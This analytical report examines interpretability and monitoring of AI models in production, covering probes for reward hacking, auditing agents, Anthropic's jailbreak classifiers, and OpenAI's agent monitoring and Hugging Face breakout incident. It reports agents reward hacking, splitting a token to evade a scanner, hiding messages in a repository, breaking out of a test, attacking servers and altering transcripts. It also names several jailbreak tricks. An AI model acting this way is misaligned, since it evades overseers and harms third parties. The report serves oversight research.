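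But both passages are about cheating without being examples of it. The signal might also activate when a model repairs a badly designed test or explains to a user how students cheat. A probe for reward hacking therefore needs testing on honest work that involves the same ideas.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases missed by the baseline, a text monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. To judge the advantage, a company would need to compare the two at the same false positive rate and confirm that the extra cases are real. The share of correct alerts would be misleading because, if at least half of all attempts involve reward hacking, a monitor that flagged everything would be right at least half the time.

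Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, but the uses it proposes are practical. A developer could pause a training run when the signal rises, and repair tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. An engineer can check such a task by hand, so a false alert does little harm.

### How much understanding is needed

None of these investigations required a complete account of how the model works. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now picks problems that matter for safety and measures progress on a proxy task, a smaller problem with a clear score. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and adding complexity only when those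 fail.

Nanda (2025) supports this in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise tests. In that work, simple steering was more effective than more complex methods.

A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to concentrate on fully understanding models' mechanisms and now favours work likely to help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that the main alternative to interpretability, monitoring a model's written reasoning, is getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A text monitor that was an adequate baseline in 2025 may therefore miss more in newer models,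 and tools that read activations could become more valuable even without improving.

Critics of the pragmatic approach think it will leave too little support for research that produces real understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has drawbacks that other methods avoid, so if both are judged by the same score, only work that scores well will survive. The essay also calls NLAs a failure by either standard, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description and the verbaliser may invent the reasoning it reports. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected more broadly that people can rarely predict the uses of the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its applications.

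The comment is a good argument for funding some open-ended research. It is a weaker argument for a company that is deciding how to oversee a product and needs a method that catches faults now. The complaint about NLAs is partly right, since their claims about a model's reasoning can't be checked directly. But the Russian replies show that an unreliable tool can still be useful when it suggests a cause people can confirm by other means.

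Understanding models would be worth more to companies if it were easier. In October 2026 Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it is easier than researchers had thought. They had long believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they run short of space, which is why many turned to SAEs. The famous example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata helped to establish that view but now thinks he and others misread the evidence. He now believes the neuron was responding to a V shape found in both, according to a Newsroom America report on the essay (2026).

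Cammarata argues that neurons in language models gain new meanings by extending old ones. One that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. Preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, suggest that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for weak activations.

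Two researchers strongly disagreed with the essay, according to the same news report. Chris Potts, who works at Stanford University, called it little more than a hunch and thought it left the hard problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, put people's understanding of a leading model's workings at less than 0.01 per cent, and objected that the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic idea of the field.

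Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent can both be right if they measure different things. Someone could name nearly every part of an engine without knowing how it runs. Finding a fault usually requires understanding how groups of neurons combine to produce a behaviour, and labelling single neurons is only a first step towards that.

Other studies support the narrower claim that neurons are worth examining. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that people can describe neurons briefly and predict when they will activate, but its team is also from Goodfire and includes Cammarata. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explaining a model's behaviour takes about as few neurons as SAE features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026)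 found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled.

In one of their examples, a neuron is active for both a question about a password-cracking tool and a question about the Bible. People can disagree about what it does because these inputs suggest two unrelated jobs, even though the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases. It makes the model more likely to write "John", which is part of the tool's name, John the Ripper, and the name of the author of the fourth Gospel.

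### Who checks the auditing agent

AI agents did much of the work in these cases. Sonnet 4.6 audited the Haiku model, Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, and GPT-5 worked out what Minder's models had learned. An engineer can now get a plausible explanation of a fault without knowing how to run patching experiments, so skill in operating the tools is losing value, but someone still has to decide whether the explanation is true.

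Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models by talking to them. When they rewarded it for eliciting worrying behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming findings, often by pressing the other model to confess. When they instead rewarded it for identifying a planted behaviour, it learned to state conclusions it had not established. In both cases the auditor was reward hacking, and its reports would have looked like successful audits to a manager who read only the findings.

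Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and by using models with no planted behaviour for half of the training cases. The best auditor changed one detail of a scenario at a time and compared the answers. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and very rarely reported a fault in a harmless model. But the planted behaviours came from hidden instructions in the prompt, and such behaviours may be easier to uncover than those a model has learned. Rosu and Wang also cite AuditBench, a set of models trained to resist auditing, on which the auditing systems companies use largely fail.

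A reviewer checking an agent's explanation needs to know enough to propose a different one and test it. For the Russian replies, the reviewer had to realise that vodka might be the cue and change the drink. The reviewer also had to know how developers assemble training data, because no description of activations mentioned a botched translation. For the calculator, the reviewer had to notice that references to deception appeared only at the end. This work requires skill in designing experiments and reading evidence, as well as detailed knowledge of the product. The reviewer also needs to know how the tool fails, for example that an NLA's output includes made-up details and that an NLA trained at the wrong layer may miss the fault completely.

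This judgement matters more when a tool's output is easy to read, because a fluent paragraph looks finished, whereas a list of unnamed SAE features obviously needs interpreting. A product engineer can try an NLA for an open model on Neuronpedia in a few minutes, and may accept its first description as the cause of a fault.

Companies can test their reviewers with audit reports for which the correct answers are known. Some reports should cover models with a planted fault, and others harmless models for which an agent has produced a convincing but false finding. The reviewers would also need access to the models, because they may be unable to detect a false finding without repeating the experiment.

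## Company reports of interpretability in production

Most of the audits of Claude and other models were special projects run by researchers. A method in production has to work on every message, and somebody has to act on its results. Four companies have confirmed that they run activation probes on real traffic: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Japanese technology company Rakuten. The first three are leading AI developers with their own interpretability specialists, while Rakuten worked with Goodfire.

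### Anthropic's filter for dangerous requests

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The classifiers screen for assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original system, from 2025, added 23 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38 per cent of live requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs much less computing.

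The older design checked prompts and answers separately, and attackers exploited this. Some split a dangerous question across several functions in a piece of code and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so the answer looked harmless on its own. Anthropic first responded with a single language model that read each answer together with its prompt. This was harder to evade but cost 50 per cent more to run.

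A cascade of two language models brought the cost down. The smaller one read all the traffic and passed about 10 per cent to the larger one, which cost three times as much to run. The smaller model therefore accounted for most of the remaining cost:

⅓ ÷ (⅓ + 0.10 × 1) = 77%

A probe avoids most of this extra computation because it uses activations that Claude computes anyway. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham's team estimate that probing every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters.

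The probe has to score an answer while Claude is still writing it, but each training label applies to a whole conversation. Many harmful conversations start harmlessly, and a probe trained on every token equally would learn to suspect those openings. The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens and weight each position's penalty by its averaged score:

weight of a position = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all positions

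If three positions in a harmful conversation score −4, 0 and 4, their weights are 0.03, 1.8 and 98.2 per cent. Training then concentrates on the third position and barely penalises the probe for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless conversation, the same formula puts most of the penalty on the highest-scoring position, where a false alarm is most likely.

In the final system, the probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. When its score passes a threshold, a specially trained Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

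final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × Haiku score

In tests on about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, a probe combined with a language model stopped more attacks than two language models combined. As with Google's probes, this is probably because the probe and the language model made fewer of the same mistakes than the two language models did. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific questions than the language models did.

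In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in a shadow deployment, where it scored live requests without affecting the answers. The probe passed 5.5 per cent of requests to Haiku, and the system would have refused 0.05 per cent of all requests.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Live requests refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts |
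|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 19 |
| One language model reads both | 150 | 0.038% | 9 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 9 |
| Probe, then Haiku | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5 |

The probe's main contribution was to reduce the computing the checks needed, and this saving is the best-supported result. The final system's refusal rate is also far below the original 0.38 per cent, but designs without a probe had already achieved most of that reduction, and two of them refused fewer requests than the final system.

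The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older rate, they would find 3.7 on average in that many attempts, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the version of Claude, the questions and the testers' rewards between some of the tests.

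A refusal rate doesn't show whether the refusals were right or how many dangerous requests got through. The 500 refused requests could have come mostly from attackers or mostly from chemistry students.

Cunningham and colleagues' list of contributions, which gives a rare view of the staff involved, names three core developers of the probe. Fourteen people, including two of those three, worked on the infrastructure for the probe and the other classifiers, and one more helped monitor classifiers on real traffic. The list doesn't show how many hours anyone worked, but it suggests that putting a probe into production takes more software engineering than interpretability research.

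### Probes in user-facing Gemini

Google has gone beyond a shadow deployment. Kramár and colleagues say their research informed Google's use of probes to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. They measured accuracy on test datasets, so their figures are weak evidence of how much misuse the live probes catch.

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares the probe designs that Google and Anthropic published that month. Google's probes look for cyberattacks, read one middle layer and check only the user's input. Anthropic's probe reads every layer and also checks the answer, so it has a better chance of catching a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. In Google's tests, known jailbreaks succeeded more than 1 per cent of the time against every method.

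Both companies built these probes to catch users who misuse a model. A model that misbehaves on its own is a different problem, partly because it might learn during further training to avoid the probe. Neither company's study tested for this.

### The incidents OpenAI was slow to stop

OpenAI has put more of its published effort into monitoring its own agents, starting with text-based monitoring. In March 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a system based on GPT-5.4 Thinking. After each coding session, the model reviewed the agent's actions and written reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people.

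A review after the session ends is too late to stop an agent that works unattended for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such an agent, which tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. A scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt, so the agent split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own even though the whole sequence was unacceptable.

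OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can interrupt it. When staff replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines on the company's network without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees.

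The model had written in its comments and its reasoning that it was getting round the scanner, so a text monitor could catch that behaviour without access to activations.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July. The next day it disclosed that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. The main events, drawn from Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, and Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, were:

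- In May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a software repository as a message board and found agents going online without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board. The people on call decided not to stop the test.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. It had reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.
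- On 19 July, agents exploited a flaw in a machine beneath their test environment and went on to gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.
- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its models' role.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had disabled some safeguards during the tests to measure the models' full abilities.

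OpenAI also says that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the monitor was not running. OpenAI's claim is hypothetical but plausible, given how openly the earlier agent had described its actions.

A lack of interpretability was therefore probably not the main cause. OpenAI had run the tests without a monitor it considered adequate, and staff let the test continue after another tool raised an alert. According to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), two employees had also warned executives months earlier that models were not being properly monitored during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly. A probe might have alerted staff earlier, but they would still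 have had to stop the test.

Henry's better argument for probes is that one that scores activations as the model runs doesn't depend on a transcript the model may later edit. The argument draws on six days that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent at OpenAI, relying mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to alter those transcripts. METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

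This is a good reason to use a probe alongside a text monitor, but it doesn't show that a probe would have detected the attack. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in either METR's report or OpenAI's. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's researchers couldn't either, so the investigators could not rerun the transcripts to examine the model's activations.

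### OpenAI's monitoring, layer by layer

In August, OpenAI paused some of its training of advanced models. Its new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The plan in the company's technical report that month was to expand the monitoring of written reasoning. By 29 October, activation probes were the first layer of a larger system for its internal traffic:

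| Layer | Component | Role in the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | Score the model's activations and escalate suspicious cases |
| 1 | Model-based reviewer | Judges the cases with a language model |
| 2 | Investigative agent | Looks into them further |
| 3 | Automated investigation | Completes the automated part of the work |
| – | Human response | Staff decide what to do and intervene |

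According to *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, the probes examine every token a model generates. OpenAI says they are meant to let responders intervene before an incident escalates, whereas its March system reviewed sessions after they had ended.

The 20 per cent figure should not be read as the cost of the probes. It dates from two months before OpenAI described this version of the system. Most of such a cost would normally come from language models reading long sessions, and probes could lower it by reducing how much those models read.

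The probes' contribution to detection is hard to measure. If every case has to pass layer 0 first, every detection involves a probe, even when a language model would have found the case without one. Suppose 100 sessions contain bad behaviour and the full cascade catches 80. If the language model would have caught 85 by reading every session, the probes saved computation but slightly reduced detection. If it would have caught only 60, they improved detection considerably.

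OpenAI could measure this by having the reviewer read every session in a random sample without seeing the probes' scores. Its evaluation programme already includes audits of current internal traffic, tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and red teaming. OpenAI could not work out the probes' share of the incidents caught from the total alone.

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour in its models from the previous six months. For much of that period, the monitoring OpenAI had publicly described was based on text, so the reports are weak evidence about what probes add.

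*Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* raises a more general doubt: finding a readable signal inside a model doesn't prove that using that signal improves safety more than simpler checks of behaviour do. The Hugging Face incident supports this doubt, because OpenAI thinks a text monitor would have been enough. Lindsey reports that recent models' written reasoning has become less informative, and if that trend continues, the argument will weaken.

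Most of the staff who respond to this system's alerts need to recognise a serious case and have the authority to stop an agent, which is where the June response failed. They don't need to know how to train a probe. OpenAI's plan after the incident also included a more centralised incident response process.

### Goodfire inside OpenAI

OpenAI has researchers who train activation classifiers, but it has also looked for expertise outside the company. In its November report on the possible acquisition, The Information named chief executive Sam Altman among the leaders who spoke with Goodfire.

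In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will assess the company from within, alongside METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

The acquisition talks suggest that interpretability specialists are still scarce, because OpenAI would have less reason to consider paying billions of dollars for a team if ordinary engineers could easily do the same work. The assessment role is weaker evidence of scarcity, because OpenAI may want an independent assessor even if its own staff have the skills.

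The two roles also conflict, because an assessor that might be bought by the company it assesses, or hopes to sell it tools, has a reason to avoid embarrassing that company. Goodfire's position is more complicated because Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, has invested in it. These interests make it more important that other assessors can check Goodfire's findings, though they don't make the findings wrong.

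### Rakuten's detection of personal data

Rakuten, which has more than 44 million monthly users in Japan, is closer to an ordinary deployer. People write to its AI agent in Japanese and English, and their messages can contain names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. Rakuten wanted to remove these details before processing the messages further. In October 2025, Goodfire described how it and Rakuten built a detector to find them.

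The detector had to run on every message and miss as little as possible. To protect customers, Goodfire also had to train it without real personal data, so it used artificial messages written by a language model. Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's production data and could not check how realistic these messages were. The detector would therefore face a large distribution shift as soon as Rakuten used it.

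Goodfire's design uses a sidecar model, a small language model that runs next to the one that answers the customer. The sidecar, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message in sections of up to 128 tokens. For every token, the system:

1. takes Llama's activations at layer 12
2. passes them through an SAE with a learned set of 32,768 features
3. gives those features to a classifier, which labels the token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

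The classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees. It takes Llama's activations as input, so Rakuten doesn't need access to the internals of its main model.

Rakuten used an interpretability method to build an efficient text filter. The filter is a probe on a second model, so it provides no information about what the main model computes.

### What Goodfire compared

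Goodfire compared the SAE probes with plain probes, attention probes and DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task. The company tested them all on artificial messages like the training data, on a mixture that included messages made to resemble real traffic, and on real messages from Rakuten.

A success could be an exact or a partial match. An exact match marked precisely the right tokens, such as a complete address and nothing else. A partial match marked at least half of those tokens as personal data of any kind.

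On real messages, the SAE probes had higher recall than all the other probes, especially the plain ones. But they only equalled DeBERTa on exact matches and did worse on partial ones. DeBERTa is also considerably smaller than Llama. Partial matches are a better measure of whether a detector noticed the personal data at all, so DeBERTa's lead there matters to a company mainly worried about missing it.

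Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning a small model is sometimes the better choice, but argues that probes are easier to extend. If Rakuten later wanted to detect passport numbers, it could train another small classifier on the features it already computes, without changing the existing detectors. To extend DeBERTa, Rakuten would have to train it further and check that its old abilities hadn't suffered, or run a second model. The accuracy tests don't measure this practical advantage of probes.

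Goodfire also compared the probe with language-model judges, which are language models asked to find the personal data and write down their answers. For this comparison it used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are personal data:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Llama scored 51 per cent as a judge, while the SAE probe on Llama's activations scored 96 per cent. Llama evidently represented much more of the relevant information than it could express when prompted. Larger models did about as well as the probe but cost from about 10 times as much for GPT-5 Mini to 500 times as much for Claude Opus 4.1. Those models are now more than a year old, so a company choosing today would need a new comparison.

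The advantage of SAE probes over plain ones surprised Goodfire, because Kantamneni and colleagues had found no consistent benefit from SAEs. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons:

- The change from artificial to real messages may have been larger than the distribution shifts in earlier studies.
- Its SAE was smaller than most, which may have prevented general concepts from splitting into many narrow features.
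- The probes classified individual tokens, while the earlier studies classified whole prompts.
- Many of the messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support.

The tests partly support the last explanation. On artificial data, SAE probes beat plain probes in Japanese and in mixed-language text but not in English alone. A company with only English-speaking customers may therefore not see the same benefit. SAE probes were also more robust when Goodfire deliberately mislabeled some of the training examples.

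Goodfire says it found the SAE probe's features very interpretable in early work, but it defers reporting those results. The published evidence supports using the SAE to give a classifier better inputs, but it doesn't show that the SAE helps Rakuten's staff understand the classifier's decisions.

Goodfire lists twelve authors for the work, from its own staff and Rakuten's, and handles correspondence about it. Rakuten put the SAE probes into use after the tests. This shows that a deployer can adopt an activation-based method with specialist help, but not that its own engineers could maintain it. The tests took place before deployment, so they don't measure how much personal data the probes have missed since.

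### Who uses probes and what companies disclose

The confirmed uses are:

| Company | Traffic | What the probes look for | Who built them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a shadow deployment | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Anthropic |
| Google | User-facing Gemini | Misuse | Google |
| OpenAI | Its own internal traffic | Misaligned or unauthorised behaviour by agents | OpenAI |
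| Rakuten | Messages to its AI agent | Personal data | Goodfire and Rakuten |

This makes one confirmed deployer outside the AI developers, though there may be others. Reflection AI has built a probe for its own model and published instructions for serving it, and Goodfire has described production monitors for Kimi K3. Banks, hospitals and software companies may use similar probes without announcing it, since companies rarely have a reason to publicise a filter for customer messages. The count also leaves out feature attribution, which finance practitioners have described using for years.

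Companies choose which systems to describe and when. Anthropic and OpenAI have reasons to show that their safeguards are improving, and Goodfire called Rakuten's project the first known business use of SAEs to monitor a language model. OpenAI's reporting framework makes disclosure more regular, but it is voluntary.

The number of cases a monitor misses is the most useful figure for judging it and one of the hardest to obtain. A company can count alerts, but to estimate misses it has to search traffic that raised none. It may also have good reason to keep details of the misses private, because they could help attackers. OpenAI's replays and Anthropic's paid testing give partial information about misses, but neither provides a miss rate for live traffic. An embedded assessor could check a random sample of ordinary sessions and publish the rate without revealing how anyone avoided the monitor.

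None of these accounts compares a team's oversight before and after its staff learned interpretability. When OpenAI added probes, it was also changing its text monitoring, security and incident response, so a fall in incidents would not show which change had helped. A company with several product teams could test whether the training improves oversight by training some teams first and giving every team the same text monitors and computing budget. It could then insert known faults into test traffic and compare how many each team found, how long each team took to find them, and whether anyone stopped the model.
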